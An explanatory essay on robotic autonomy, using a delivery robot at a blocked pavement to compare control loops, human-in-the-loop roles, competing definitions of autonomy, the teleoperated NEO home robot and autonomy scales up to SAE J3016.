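# What robotic autonomy means: human-machine control loops and the black-box problem in assigning responsibility

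## What is a robot's decision loop, and where can a person stand in it?

Robotic autonomy is the capacity of a robot to carry out a task with little or no human guidance while it runs. Driverless cars, warehouse vehicles, drones, certain weapons and the small wheeled robots that deliver meals all have some of it. Few of these machines work entirely without people. Somebody sets the task, and somebody usually monitors the robot, helps when it gets stuck, or is able to stop it. The decisions left to those people vary greatly between robots, and calling a robot "autonomous" doesn't specify them. This makes it harder, after an accident, for an investigator or a court to work out who could have intervened, and when. Control engineering has a fairly exact way of describing what a robot does from moment to moment, and the discussion below builds on it.

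### Control loops, fast and slow

A control loop is a repeated cycle in which a system measures its situation, compares the measurement with a goal, chooses an action and measures again. A thermostat runs one. Baker, Wojcik and Phillips (2025), in *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft*, set out the standard parts, and the same parts fit the wheels of a delivery robot. Suppose the robot should roll at 1.2 metres per second. Engineers call this desired value the reference, *r*. A sensor on the wheel measures the actual speed, and a filter removes some of the noise to give an estimate, *f*. The controller, a small program, computes the error:

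*e = r − f*

The controller then turns the error into a command to the motor, which is the actuator, the part that produces movement. A simple rule is to change the motor's power at each cycle by an amount proportional to the error, Δ*u* = *K·e*, where *K* is a number that the designer picks. When the pavement starts to climb and the robot slows to 1.0 metres per second, the error is 0.2, and the power keeps rising until the error is gone. The controller needs no separate information about the hill, because the hill's effect shows up in the speed measurement. If *K* is too large, the robot overshoots and lurches back and forth, so much of control engineering is about keeping the error both small and bounded.

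The wheel loop's reference speed of 1.2 metres per second comes from a path-following loop, which compares the robot's position with a planned path and outputs a speed and a turning rate. A slower process plans the route to serve a task, such as getting a meal to a particular door before it goes cold. The loops are nested, with each slower one setting the goal of the faster one beneath it. According to *Autonomy*, a page of an online survey of human-robot interaction, many researchers deliberately build robots this way, keeping quick reactions in the lower layers, separate from reasoning about plans and goals.

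*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), gives typical rates for a small four-rotor drone. Its flight controller runs at around 200 cycles a second, its trajectory planner at about 10, and the software that maintains its three-dimensional map at about 2. A pavement robot does not have to stay in the air, so its rates will differ, but the order from fastest to slowest should be the same.

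Serve Robotics, an American company that had over 2,000 pavement robots at the end of 2025, gives their top speed as 18 kilometres an hour, or 5 metres a second, in its annual report for that year (*Form 10-K*). At the drone's rates, a robot moving at that speed would travel 2.5 centimetres between cycles of the fastest loop, half a metre between trajectory updates, and 2.5 metres between map updates. If a remote operator needed ten seconds to look at a video picture and reply, it would travel 50 metres. No one can usefully take part in the wheel loop, whatever the company's policy on human control, but a decision about which street to use can easily wait for a person.

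### Four stages and a blocked pavement

A second description divides the cycle into stages. John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and strategist, split a pilot's decision-making into four steps, observe, orient, decide and act, and argued that the pilot who completed them faster and more accurately had the advantage in a dogfight. Soldiers, business writers and engineers adopted the scheme. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) give an engineering counterpart with four stages: information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. Marra and McNeil (2013) match the two lists step for step in *Understanding "the Loop"*, a law-review article about drones. "Decide" here means only that a program ends up with one option out of several, with no psychology implied.

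A delivery robot carrying a hot meal might come to a pallet of bricks that a builder has left across the pavement. There is a narrow gap between the pallet and the wall on one side, and the kerb and road are on the other.

- **Information acquisition.** Cameras record images, and a laser scanner measures the distance to every surface around the robot.
- **Information analysis.** Software turns these readings into a description. The object ahead is solid, it is not moving and it is not a person. The gap by the wall is about 70 centimetres wide, and the robot is 60.
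- **Decision selection.** The robot could wait, squeeze through the gap, drop off the kerb and pass on the road, turn back and take another street, or stop and call a person. A program compares the options that its designers have allowed, by risk and delay for instance, and picks one.
- **Action implementation.** The choice becomes a path, the path becomes speeds and turning rates, and the wheel loop carries them out.

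Marra and McNeil's similar example of an imaginary robot passing a boulder shows how much the stages depend on one another. A robot whose sensors miss the open ground beside the boulder cannot choose to go there, however good its decision software is. One that interprets its readings too slowly may have to stop while it does so to avoid hitting the boulder. The third stage can be very simple. In one variant, the robot stops at any obstacle and calls its operator. In another, it turns left, advances five feet and turns right again, repeating this until the way is clear.

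Both schemes are simplifications. Marra and McNeil report that Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledged this, and that one reason is that the stages overlap in time. The delivery robot keeps sensing while it moves. As it rolls towards the gap, new laser readings may lower the estimate from 70 centimetres to 62, and the program may drop the plan halfway through. Gammelli and colleagues suggest thinking of a robot as a graph of components, each running at its own rate on the newest data it can get, and treating the single loop as an abstraction.

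Some robots have no separate middle stages. In the mid-1980s Brooks, Arkin and others built robots from modules that linked sensors directly to actions, sometimes with no internal picture of the world. Learned controllers, programs whose behaviour comes from training on data, can also lack these stages. *CostNav* (Kim, Seong and colleagues, 2025) simulated a commercial model of delivery robot running several kinds of software. One kind used a prebuilt map, a conventional planner and a laser-based layer for avoiding obstacles. Another, CANVAS, was trained on about 40 hours of driving by human operators and turned camera images and a sketched goal directly into speed commands. An engineer can point to the place where the conventional software chose a way round an obstacle, but CANVAS has no such place. Any robot still has to do the jobs that the four stages name, so the stages work well enough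 as terms for asking which of those jobs a person does.

### In, on and out of the loop

A person can deal with the pallet from several positions. In teleoperation, a person watches the video and steers the robot through the gap with a joystick, doing nearly all the analysis and selection and leaving only motor control to the machine. In supervisory control, a person sets the destination and monitors progress while computers run the faster control loops. The person's role is narrower in remote assistance, where the robot stops and sends a request, a person picks "take the gap" from a screen, and the robot drives itself. *Attune* (2026) describes robot operators' work as covering this whole range, from direct control to monitoring with very little intervention. Starship, another delivery company, describes remote assistance on an undated web page, where a robot in difficulty alerts the operations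 team and a remote assistant helps it.

A second set of terms describes how much say the person has. A person is *in the loop* when the robot needs approval for each action, so it proposes the gap and waits until somebody agrees. A person is *on the loop* when the robot acts on its own while somebody watches and can stop it. A person is *out of the loop* when nobody takes any part after the robot starts. Marra and McNeil complained in 2013 that people arguing about drones used these phrases too loosely to distinguish one machine from another.

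The phrase "in the loop" is imprecise largely because it implies that a robot has only one loop. A robot has many, and a person can be in some of them but not others. Serve Robotics describes an example in an account written for investors. Remote supervisors follow its fleet by video and can help at road crossings or when a robot gets stuck. Elsewhere, within the places and conditions they were designed for, the robots can run "without humans in the loop for periods of time", so one supervisor can look after several deliveries at once. The robots also have an emergency brake, which is supposed to override a supervisor's command and stop the robot if the supervisor unintentionally steers it towards a collision.

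| Loop | What it settles | Rough pace | Where the person stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel speed | How much power the motors get | Many cycles a second | Out |
| Emergency braking | Whether to stop before a collision | A fraction of a second | Out, and the brake overrides the supervisor |
| Local path | Which way to go round an obstacle | Several cycles a second | On if a supervisor is watching, otherwise out |
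| Crossing a road, or getting unstuck | Whether and how to go on | Seconds to minutes | In, where the supervisor takes part |
| Recovery | Who fetches a damaged robot | Minutes or longer | In, with a team member on the spot |

The paces in the table are estimates. The person's position in the first row is inferred from the pace alone, and the other positions are based on Serve Robotics' account. "There is a human in the loop" is true of this robot at some crossings but not of its braking, so the claim is incomplete unless it specifies which loop. Naming the stage also helps, because a supervisor who chooses when to cross may be relying entirely on the robot's cameras to see the crossing. In the braking loop, the robot can override the person, which reverses the usual arrangement.

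### Automation and autonomy

Engineers often distinguish automation from autonomy. Roughly, automation means getting a task done with little or no human involvement, usually in surroundings that people have arranged to limit surprises. Autonomy also involves selecting actions during operation, in surroundings that the designers could not fully specify. Gammelli and colleagues draw a similar line, and their example of automation is a welding robot in a purpose-built factory. Baker and colleagues use the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner, which, unlike an ordinary one, takes over the householder's decision about when and where to vacuum.

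As Marra and McNeil note, there is no sharp line between automation and autonomy. A delivery robot that halts at every obstacle and calls for help looks automated in that respect. One that compares going through a gap, using the road and taking the next street looks more autonomous, but its designers wrote or trained that comparison too, so someone could call it automation with more branches. Definitions of autonomy also differ, and engineers have built numbered scales to grade the cases between the extremes.

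### What an onlooker can tell, and who is responsible

It is hard to tell where people stand in a robot's control loop just by watching the robot. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent more than 120 hours over two weeks following delivery robots through two districts of Seoul, and interviewed the people who worked with and around them. Human operators walked behind the robots, using smartphones and hand controllers to adjust routes and speed and to deal with faults. The operators typically wore casual clothes and face masks to blend into the crowd, so the robots appeared to find their way unassisted. Cheon and Shin call this "staged autonomy". Both districts were state-supported test areas, so the finding does not carry over to every commercial fleet, but it shows that a robot that seems autonomous may have an operator nearby.

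A passer-by in Seoul who saw one of these robots go round a pallet would know the input, a blocked pavement, and the output, a detour. A system described only by its inputs and outputs is called a black box, but the term has two senses that are easily confused. It can mean that nobody understands how the system works inside. Engineers may have every number in a learned controller, for example, and still be unable to explain why it chose the road over the gap. It can also mean that the observer hasn't looked inside. In Seoul, anyone who asked the right person could have learned who was steering. The first problem requires research, while the second only requires somebody to go and look. A trade secret doesn't fit neatly into either sense, because the manufacturer knows how the system works but a court does not.

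The word "responsibility" also covers several relations. Suppose the delivery robot leaves the kerb to get round the pallet, and a cyclist swerves and falls. Everything that helped cause the fall has causal responsibility, including the pallet, the robot's software and any operator who approved the manoeuvre. Role responsibility is the set of duties that come with a position, such as a supervisor's duty to watch road crossings. Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves blame or praise, and it usually depends on what that person knew and could control. Legal responsibility is what a statute or a court makes a person or a company answer for, through compensation or punishment. The same person may not bear all four. An operator who had two seconds and a blurred picture may have helped cause the fall and had a duty to prevent it, yet deserve little blame, while the employer is legally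 responsible for paying compensation.

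## Why is the word autonomy so often left undefined in robotics?

Anyone trying to work out who could have kept the delivery robot on the pavement would want to know what its makers meant by calling it autonomous. Even researchers often leave the word undefined. The best evidence comes from human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots work together. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) reviewed 500 papers from the field and found an explicit definition of autonomy in only 98.

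### How 500 papers used the word

Kim and colleagues searched two conferences and two journals for items with "autonomy", "autonomous" or a related word in the title, abstract or keywords, up to the end of July 2023. They excluded 262 items in other formats, such as extended abstracts and videos, which left 500 full papers. Four researchers sorted a first batch of 40 to agree on the categories. One researcher then sorted each of the other 460 and consulted the others about ambiguous cases.

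| How the paper used the word | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stated a definition | 98 | 19.6% |
| Implied a definition | 137 | 27.4% |
| Used it only as a label | 238 | 47.6% |
| Used it only when describing earlier research | 16 | 3.2% |
| Applied it only to people | 11 | 2.2% |

A paper implied a definition if, for instance, it said that a robot had to work without operators and therefore run "fully autonomously". A label is a phrase like "autonomous social robot" with no further explanation.

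In 178 of the 235 papers with a stated or implied definition, autonomy meant that the robot ran without an operator's involvement, which Kim and colleagues call operational autonomy. They assumed that authors who only used the label had the same definition in mind, if they had any. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody asked those authors. If the label-only papers were like the others, autonomy would have meant something else in about one in four of them.

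The search picked up only papers that used the word prominently, so the 238 do more than mention it in passing. Some may still not need a definition, and a study of how pedestrians react to a robot's voice can probably do without one. Deciding what counts as an implied definition also takes judgement, and usually one person made the decision. Researchers in this field think about operators more than most engineers do, so the proportions could be quite different in research on mapping or motors, for example.

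### Six things that autonomy can mean

Kim and colleagues sorted the definitions they found, along with ideas from philosophy, psychology and law, into six forms of autonomy. The delivery robot could have a lot of one form and little of another.

| Form | What varies | An example from the delivery robot | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | How far the robot runs without an operator | Nobody steers or helps between the restaurant and the door | 178 |
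| Shared | How far operator and robot both work towards a goal | A remote assistant picks the gap and the robot drives through it | 49 |
| Cognitive | How much reasoning and deciding the robot does | Its software compares the gap, the road and another street | 34 |
| Non-deterministic | How much behaviour the designers left open beforehand | It starts with an address and no list of turns | 18 |
| Physical | How freely the robot moves, and for how long | Its battery lasts a whole round of deliveries | 4 |
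| Intentional | How far the robot pursues a goal stored in its memory | It holds the destination in memory and heads for it | 3 |

The counts add up to more than 235 because some papers used several forms.

The difference between operational and intentional autonomy is easiest to see in a robot that wanders at random. It has complete operational autonomy because no operator is involved, but it has no intentional autonomy because it has no goal. Many older schemes cannot describe such a machine because they divide a fixed amount of control between human and robot, so if the human does 90 per cent, the robot must do 10. Kim and colleagues measure the human's and the robot's contributions separately. In a drone swarm, for example, the operator and the drones may both be heavily involved, while in plain teleoperation the operator does nearly everything.

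Shared autonomy requires input from both human and machine. It covers two arrangements that have quite different consequences after an accident. In shared control, human and machine commands act on the robot at the same time, as when a supervisor steers and an automatic brake intervenes. In traded control, the human and machine take turns, as in Kim and colleagues' example of a householder who carries a robotic vacuum cleaner from room to room and leaves it to clean each one.

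"Non-deterministic" is a confusing name for this form of autonomy. In computing, a deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. A conventional route planner can do that and still score high, because its designers never wrote the route down. A robot with the instructions "forward one metre, turn left, forward one metre" scores low. Kim and colleagues admit that nobody has a clear way to measure the cases in between. One could count the "if" statements in the code, or the variety of places where the robot can work, but the program would still determine what the robot did in any given situation.

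Cognitive autonomy includes moral reasoning as well as ordinary decisions, and one of its more striking forms is the ability to disregard a human command. Only one paper in the review used a robot with that ability. Serve Robotics' emergency brake, which can override a supervisor, also has it to a modest degree.

These distinctions may explain conflicting findings about trust in robots. Kim and colleagues cite one study in which more autonomy increased people's trust in a robot and another in which it reduced it. They suggest that the first study measured how little a human intervened, and the second how sophisticated the robot's reasoning was. If so, both results could be correct. A customer may be happier with a delivery robot that rarely needs human help, but more uneasy about one that makes its own plans.

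The suggestion is plausible, but Kim and colleagues ran no experiment to test it. The second study was a qualitative study of a robot in a public place, so the setting might explain some of the difference. An experiment that varied the operator's involvement and the robot's reasoning separately, on the same machine, would be a better test.

### Five definitions at the same pallet

Authors who do define autonomy disagree about which machines have it, and three versions of the delivery robot illustrate their disagreements. At the pallet of bricks, the first follows a detour that its designers wrote in advance. The second compares several routes around it and picks one. The third stops and waits for a remote assistant to choose a route.

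*The Need for a Meta-Architecture for Robot Autonomy* (Muñoz Gutiérrez and Steinbauer-Wagner, 2022) quotes a very wide definition by Franklin and Graesser. They define an autonomous agent as part of an environment that it senses and changes over time to serve "its own agenda", with its actions influencing what it senses later. Franklin and Graesser accepted that this includes a thermostat. By the same reasoning, it includes the loop that keeps the delivery robot's wheels at the right speed, even while a person is steering with a joystick.

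The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, defined autonomy for one action at a time in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), as quoted in Bornstein's *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (2015). Under this definition, a system has autonomy in a given action if it can perform that action automatically or is "self-governing" in that action within set limits. Stopping at an obstacle can therefore be autonomous even if the robot does not control where it goes next.

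In *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*, Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014) require an autonomous robot to sense its environment, plan on that basis and act towards a task-specific goal without external control, though a person may supply the goal. They treat autonomy as a matter of degree, with teleoperation at one end. Gammelli and colleagues, in their 2026 textbook, define autonomy as the capacity to perceive the environment and pursue objectives without direct external guidance, particularly from human operators, and they treat decision-making as central to it.

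The strictest of the five comes from Kaber's 2018 framework, which Schraagen discusses in connection with military systems in *Bounded Autonomy*. Kaber requires viability (the system can keep functioning in its surroundings), independence from other agents' help, and self-governance (the freedom to define its own goals and work out a strategy). Kaber calls a system that lacks even one of these automated, and rejects the term "semi-autonomous".

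| Definition | Fixed detour | Compares and picks | Waits for an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin and Graesser | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Defense Science Board | Autonomous in making the detour | Autonomous in choosing the way | Autonomous in stopping only |
| Beer and colleagues | Doubtful, since it plans nothing | Autonomous to a high degree | Autonomous in part |
| Gammelli and colleagues | Closer to automation | Autonomous | Not for this decision |
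| Kaber | Automated | Automated | Automated |

The entries apply each definition's wording to a case its source does not discuss, and some are debatable. For example, Franklin and Graesser's phrase "own agenda" might exclude a robot that gets all its goals from a dispatcher, but that reading makes it hard to explain why their definition includes the thermostat.

The robot that compares its options satisfies every definition so far except Kaber's, which no delivery robot could satisfy while a customer decides where the food goes. But Muñoz Gutiérrez and Steinbauer-Wagner also quote a second Defense Science Board definition, which requires an autonomous system to "independently compose and select among different courses of action". If the designers supplied the whole list of options, the robot selects but arguably doesn't compose, so it may not satisfy this definition.

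Where a definition sets the threshold for autonomy can matter a good deal. Schraagen gives the example of close-in weapon systems, guns that defend ships against incoming missiles. Engineers developed them in the 1970s without AI, yet they count as autonomous under the US Defense Department's definition, though not under Kaber's. Schraagen notes that under a high threshold, many weapons would be merely "highly automated" but just as lethal.

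### Why authors might leave it out

Kim and colleagues counted definitions but didn't ask researchers why they had left the word undefined, so every explanation relies on indirect evidence. The most ordinary explanation is that researchers think the meaning is obvious. The 178 papers give this some support, since a researcher whose colleagues use the word to mean "no operator" may see no reason to define it.

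Another explanation is the word's history. "Autonomy" joins the Greek words for "self" and "law", and people applied it to states and persons long before they applied it to robots. A region is autonomous if it governs itself. For Kant, autonomous people follow a moral law that their own reason gives them. Kim and colleagues find two main meanings in this older usage, self-determination and independence from outside control. Operational autonomy retains the independence but little of the self-determination. Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, similarly distinguishes weak autonomy, choosing the means to a goal that somebody else has set, from strong autonomy, setting one's own goals and values. A delivery robot has at most weak autonomy.

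The older meaning causes trouble outside the laboratory. Erwin's *Expert advice to Pentagon* quotes the Defense Science Board's complaint that, among journalists and some military leaders, the word "often conjures images" of computers taking uncontrolled action. This is good evidence of misunderstanding, but it doesn't show why researchers omit definitions. The word's history could just as well prompt them to be careful, as it did the Board. Kim and colleagues also found that free will seldom came up in the papers they reviewed, so it seems unlikely that many of the researchers were struggling with Kant's concept of autonomy.

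Autonomy may also be hard to define because it depends on the task, the surroundings and the people involved. Scharre (2015), in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, argues that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless unless one specifies the task. An "autonomous car", for example, drives itself, but a person chooses the destination. Schraagen adds that autonomy depends on the surroundings, since a driverless car may cope in a sunny state but not in a harsh winter. The same is true of human beings, the usual model of autonomy, who would not survive long outside the Earth's atmosphere.

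A robot can be independent of one person while relying on another. One paper in Kim and colleagues' review examined how an "autonomous delivery robot" should ask for help. Such a robot might never need help from its operator but still need a passer-by to move a bicycle out of its way.

Scharre and Schraagen support this point with argument and examples rather than data, and it is convincing as a point about meaning. It explains why "this robot is autonomous" is an incomplete statement, but it explains less well why authors leave it incomplete. Whether a substance is "soluble" also depends on circumstances, so chemists name the liquid and the temperature. Roboticists could similarly name the task and the conditions.

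There is better evidence that different groups need the word for different purposes. Scharre distinguishes three uses: the machine's relationship to a human controller, the machine's complexity, and the kind of decision handed over to it. These vary independently. A land mine and a toaster are both simple devices that work without a person once set, but the decision the land mine carries out is far riskier. A commander may care most about the relationship to the controller, a programmer about the complexity, and a safety regulator about the decision.

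Kim and colleagues' review documents some of this variety. Medical writers use autonomy to mean a patient's freedom from hindrance, and researchers in human-computer interaction use it to mean the user's freedom from the computer's restrictions. In both cases, the word describes a person rather than a machine. The six forms show that definitions also vary within a single field. But one form accounts for three-quarters of the definitions, so differing needs probably explain confusion between fields better than they explain why writers within this one leave the word undefined.

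Some authors use autonomy as the name of a goal. Kim and colleagues quote a study that calls full autonomy "an essential objective", and others that describe it as "not yet practical" or "far from reality". Yamada begins by calling the construction of autonomous entities a fundamental goal of AI research. People can work towards a goal for years without agreeing on what would count as reaching it. Kim and colleagues observe that "full" autonomy has a fairly clear meaning only for operational autonomy, where it means almost no involvement by the operator. It's unclear what full physical or cognitive autonomy would be.

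Predictions about driverless cars show that people use the word "autonomy" for an aim. Schraagen recalls that Elon Musk predicted in 2015 that "complete autonomy" would arrive in 2017, and that General Motors promised in 2017 to mass-produce fully autonomous vehicles in 2019. Neither happened on time. Driverless cars did arrive later, and Gammelli and colleagues include one of Waymo's in a set of pictures of autonomous robots in use around the world. Whether Waymo's cars are what Musk predicted depends on what he meant by "complete." The conjecture that using "autonomy" for an aim leads people to omit definitions is sensible but unproven.

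### The NEO household robot

The remaining explanation is commercial. A company may gain by calling a product autonomous, and if it defined the word precisely, it could have to list what the product can't do. The best-documented recent case is NEO, a humanoid robot for the home made by the California company 1X.

1X began taking orders for its humanoid robot NEO in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, reports 1X's claim that NEO is the "world's first consumer-ready humanoid robot", but adds that it still needs help. According to TBPN Digest (2025), the company's FAQ stated that NEO "works autonomously by default". The launch announcement, relayed in Robotics 24/7's *1X announces NEO consumer-ready humanoid robot pre-order details, with $200 deposit*, said that owners could schedule a "1X Expert"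 to guide NEO through any chore it didn't know, which would also help it learn.

The company's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, was plainer when he told Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal that anyone buying NEO for delivery in 2026 must accept that human teleoperators would control it and see inside the home through its cameras (DroneXL, 2025). 1X wanted the data from these sessions to improve the product. Stern saw no autonomous actions during her test, according to Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for Neo Home Robot*. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* credits NEO with a few basic abilities, such as opening a door, and suggests that anything taking more than 30 seconds was probably beyond it. In November 2025, *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid* (Crowe, 2025) described a major gap between what the robot could do and the autonomous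 robot 1X was promising for 2026.

In a later press release, 1X claimed that NEO was starting to learn on its own, with a new model that could generate and carry out actions "across countless scenarios". OODA Loop reported in 2026 that 1X had still not specified which functions would work autonomously at launch and which might need a person.

It would be unfair to call this concealment, since 1X advertised its experts and its chief executive told a national newspaper about them. "Autonomously by default" may be accurate if NEO acts alone whenever nobody has booked an expert. But a buyer cannot tell from the phrase whether the robot or an employee will fold the laundry. In Kim and colleagues' terms, NEO could have high operational autonomy for opening doors and almost none for most of the chores people would buy it to do.

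Other makers are vague too, at least in their videos. *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), from the little-known site Token Runner, checked whether ten videos from six makers of humanoid robots, or the makers' own pages, stated that the robot was acting by itself. Three did, all from Figure. One, from AGIBOT, did so in part, and five, from Unitree, Boston Dynamics and UBTECH, did not. The tenth, from 1X, had no captions to check. None stated when a person was steering. The sample is small, and the count covers only the labels, so a robot in an unlabelled video may well have been acting alone.

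In these cases, companies used the word, or left the question open, where a more exact statement might have made the product less attractive. The cases don't show that anyone at 1X chose the wording to mislead. They also don't explain the 238 papers, whose authors mostly weren't selling robots. Academic researchers may have their own reasons to make a machine sound advanced. Schraagen describes a "fake it till you make it" attitude among technology's believers, who claim that new developments would get no funding without it. This is an observation about a culture, and nobody appears to have tested whether the attitude affects how papers define their terms.

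### Is a loose word good enough?

Many roboticists work without a shared definition. A roboticist writing on the blog Robotistry contrasts the field with electrical engineering, where terms such as resistance and current have settled definitions. Arguments about what counts as a robot were once fierce but are now "cocktail party conversation". One possible reason is that people in the field now accept a speaker's or author's definition for the length of a talk or paper and concentrate on the content.

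Leaving the word undefined is sensible at a conference. An experimenter who compares a robot under an operator's control with the same robot running alone needs only to describe the two conditions. Readers can follow the result whether or not they would call the second one "autonomous". A single official definition might even do harm if it hid differences that matter to the people using it. Scharre complains about the confusion as much as anyone, but he asks people to name the task rather than offering another all-purpose scheme.

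Robotistry does acknowledge a drawback for teaching, because no introductory textbook can give beginners a definition that everybody accepts as close enough. Gammelli and colleagues now give their students a definition, but as the pallet example shows, a student who moved to another laboratory might find the same robot classified differently.

A more serious problem is that local definitions only work if authors write them down, and fewer than half of the 500 papers stated or even implied one. The omission may do little harm within a single study, but it does more when someone combines studies, as with the two results on trust, because the reader cannot tell whether the experimenters varied the same thing.

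People outside the field are worse off, because a buyer, an insurer or a cyclist's lawyer wasn't at the talk where the speaker explained the term. They need to know which decisions the machine makes and under what conditions, and a maker can state that in ordinary words even if roboticists never agree on a definition. Without using the word "autonomous", a maker could write, "On dry pavements the robot finds its own way round obstacles, but it crosses a road only when a supervisor approves." That would help the lawyer more than any of the five definitions.

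## Can a robot's autonomy be placed on a scale?

A maker needs a paragraph to describe a robot this way, decision by decision. Buyers, regulators and engineers often want something shorter, preferably a number for comparing machines. Researchers have proposed many such scales, but they measure different things, so the same delivery robot can rank near the top of one and in the middle of another.

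### Ten levels for one decision

The best-known scale dates back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms and sensors. The scale's ten levels rank the ways a person and a computer can share a decision. Marra and McNeil reproduce the wording that Sheridan and two colleagues used in 2000. Applied to the pallet of bricks, the levels are roughly as follows.

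| Level | What happens at the pallet |
|---|---|
| 1 | The computer gives no help, and a person works out the route |
| 2 | The computer lists every option: the gap, the road, another street, waiting |
| 3 | It narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | It suggests one, the gap, and the person may choose something else |
| 5 | It suggests the gap and drives through if the person approves |
| 6 | It drives through unless the person vetoes this within a set time |
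| 7 | It drives through, then always tells the person |
| 8 | It drives through and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | It drives through, and a program decides whether to tell the person |
| 10 | It decides everything and ignores the person |

At level 5 the robot needs a person's approval before it acts, while at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time. If the supervisor is busy with another robot and never answers, a level 5 robot stays where it is and the meal goes cold, but a level 6 robot drives into the gap when the time runs out. The person is in the loop at level 5 and on the loop at level 6. However, a robot that allowed only half a second for a veto would still be at level 6, even though no supervisor could respond that quickly.

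Marra and McNeil describe levels 6 to 9 as leaving the operator varying degrees of approval or veto, but only level 6 mentions a veto. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ in what the operator finds out afterwards. The scale therefore measures authority in its lower part and reporting in most of its upper part. Both matter after an accident, but a robot could easily combine a strict approval rule with poor records.

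### A level for each stage

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted a basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They gave each of the four stages of the decision loop its own level, so a robot has a profile of four values. A delivery robot might gather and interpret nearly all its own data, leave the decision to cross a road to a supervisor (level 5), and then do all the driving.

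The ten levels suit some stages better than others. A robot choosing a route can suggest one option or allow time for a veto, but it is hard to say what either would mean when the robot is measuring the distance to a wall. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a review of research on farm robots, applies the ten-point scale only to the decision and action stages.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory built the stages into a scale that runs from 0, a remotely piloted vehicle, to 10, a fully autonomous one. For each level, a chart describes what the machine does when it observes, orients, decides and acts. Marra and McNeil give the example of a machine that is at level 10 for observing, because it is aware of everything around it, but at level 5 for deciding, because it can avoid collisions but needs human help with larger aims. Level 4 describes a vehicle that adapts to faults and events,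 while level 5 requires several vehicles to coordinate, because the laboratory was partly concerned with operators who control several at once. However well it dealt with the pallet, a delivery robot working alone could hardly get past level 4.

A profile contains more information than a single number, but it can't always rank two robots. In *Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2018) divides autonomy into five functions: perception, modeling the surroundings, choosing goals, planning, and adapting through learning and reasoning. For each function, either a human assists or the machine works alone. A thermostat performs none of the five, so Sifakis classes it as automated, disagreeing with Franklin and Graesser. Sifakis notes that this scheme gives only a partial order, and only among machines with the same goals.

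In a partial order, some pairs have no ranking. Let *pᵢ(A)* be robot A's level at stage *i*. Then A is at least as autonomous as B if

*pᵢ(A) ≥ pᵢ(B)* for every stage *i*.

If one robot has a higher level of autonomy at one stage and a second robot has a higher level at another, neither outranks the other. Suppose their profiles are A = (9, 8, 4, 9) and B = (6, 6, 8, 9), both invented, where the third number is the level at the decision stage. A simple average puts A ahead, by 7.5 to 7.25. If someone counts the decision stage twice because it matters most after an accident, B leads by 7.4 to 6.8. Any single figure depends on such a choice of weights. Averaging also treats the levels as equally spaced, but they are only ranks, and there is no obvious reason why moving from 4 to 5 should add as much autonomy as moving from 8 to 9.

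### Scales with several dimensions

The ALFUS framework (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), associated with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, takes into account the complexity of the mission and environment as well as independence from humans. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, quotes Huang and colleagues, who described the framework in 2007, as saying that autonomy "cannot be separated from its context".

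Pittman also describes a method that Meakin proposed in 2021 for scoring the human-independence dimension. Roughly, an assessor counts the changes in the surroundings during a task, subtracts the number of times a supervisor stepped in, divides the result by the number of changes and multiplies by ten. With 40 changes and 4 interventions, a robot scores 9. A robot in a quiet corridor and one in a crowded market could both score 9, so the framework also needs its other two dimensions.

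Marra and McNeil use three attributes, taken from work by the engineers Jones and Leammukda: how often an operator must interact with the machine, how much uncertainty in its surroundings it can tolerate, and how assertive it is. Assertiveness here means how far the machine can, without asking anyone, change its plan to finish the job.

In their example of assertiveness, the robot can get past the boulder only by jumping, which has an 80 per cent chance of success, but it normally considers only actions with at least a 90 per cent chance. An unassertive robot stops, turns back or calls for help. A more assertive one lowers its threshold and jumps. A delivery robot could treat a drop off the kerb in the same way. Greater assertiveness would get more meals delivered but also lead to more collisions, so a high score on this attribute isn't necessarily good.

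A real machine can rate high on one attribute and low on the others. The Tomahawk cruise missile of the Gulf War was very autonomous by the first attribute, because it needed almost nothing from an operator after launch. But it could only fly over terrain mapped in advance and couldn't switch targets in flight, so it was hardly autonomous by the other two.

Hellström (2012), in *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots*, introduces the term "autonomous power" for the amount and level of actions, interactions and decisions that a machine can perform on its own. A land mine needs no operator but has very little autonomous power. Hellström plots weapons and robots by autonomous power and lethality, but places them by intuition and accepts that their positions are debatable. Marra and McNeil's concept of assertiveness has the same weakness because it has no agreed unit.

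Medical robotics has a scheme that also covers the people involved. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, says that a single label could hide important differences. It recommends reporting what the robot can sense, plan or carry out, what the AI can recommend, how far the work can proceed without continuous input, and who sets goals, approves risky actions, overrides the system and remains accountable. Of these schemes, it comes closest to answering the question an accident investigator would ask.

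### Road vehicles and their operating limits

The scale most familiar to the public is probably J3016, a standard for driving automation from SAE International, an engineering standards body. It has six levels, which mainly define the roles of the car and the person.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over if the automation can't continue |
|---|---|---|---|
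| 0 | Person | Person | Person |
| 1 | Person, with help from the car | Person | Person |
| 2 | Car | Person | Person |
| 3 | Car | Car | Person, when the car requests it |
| 4 | Car | Car | Car |
| 5 | Car | Car | Car |

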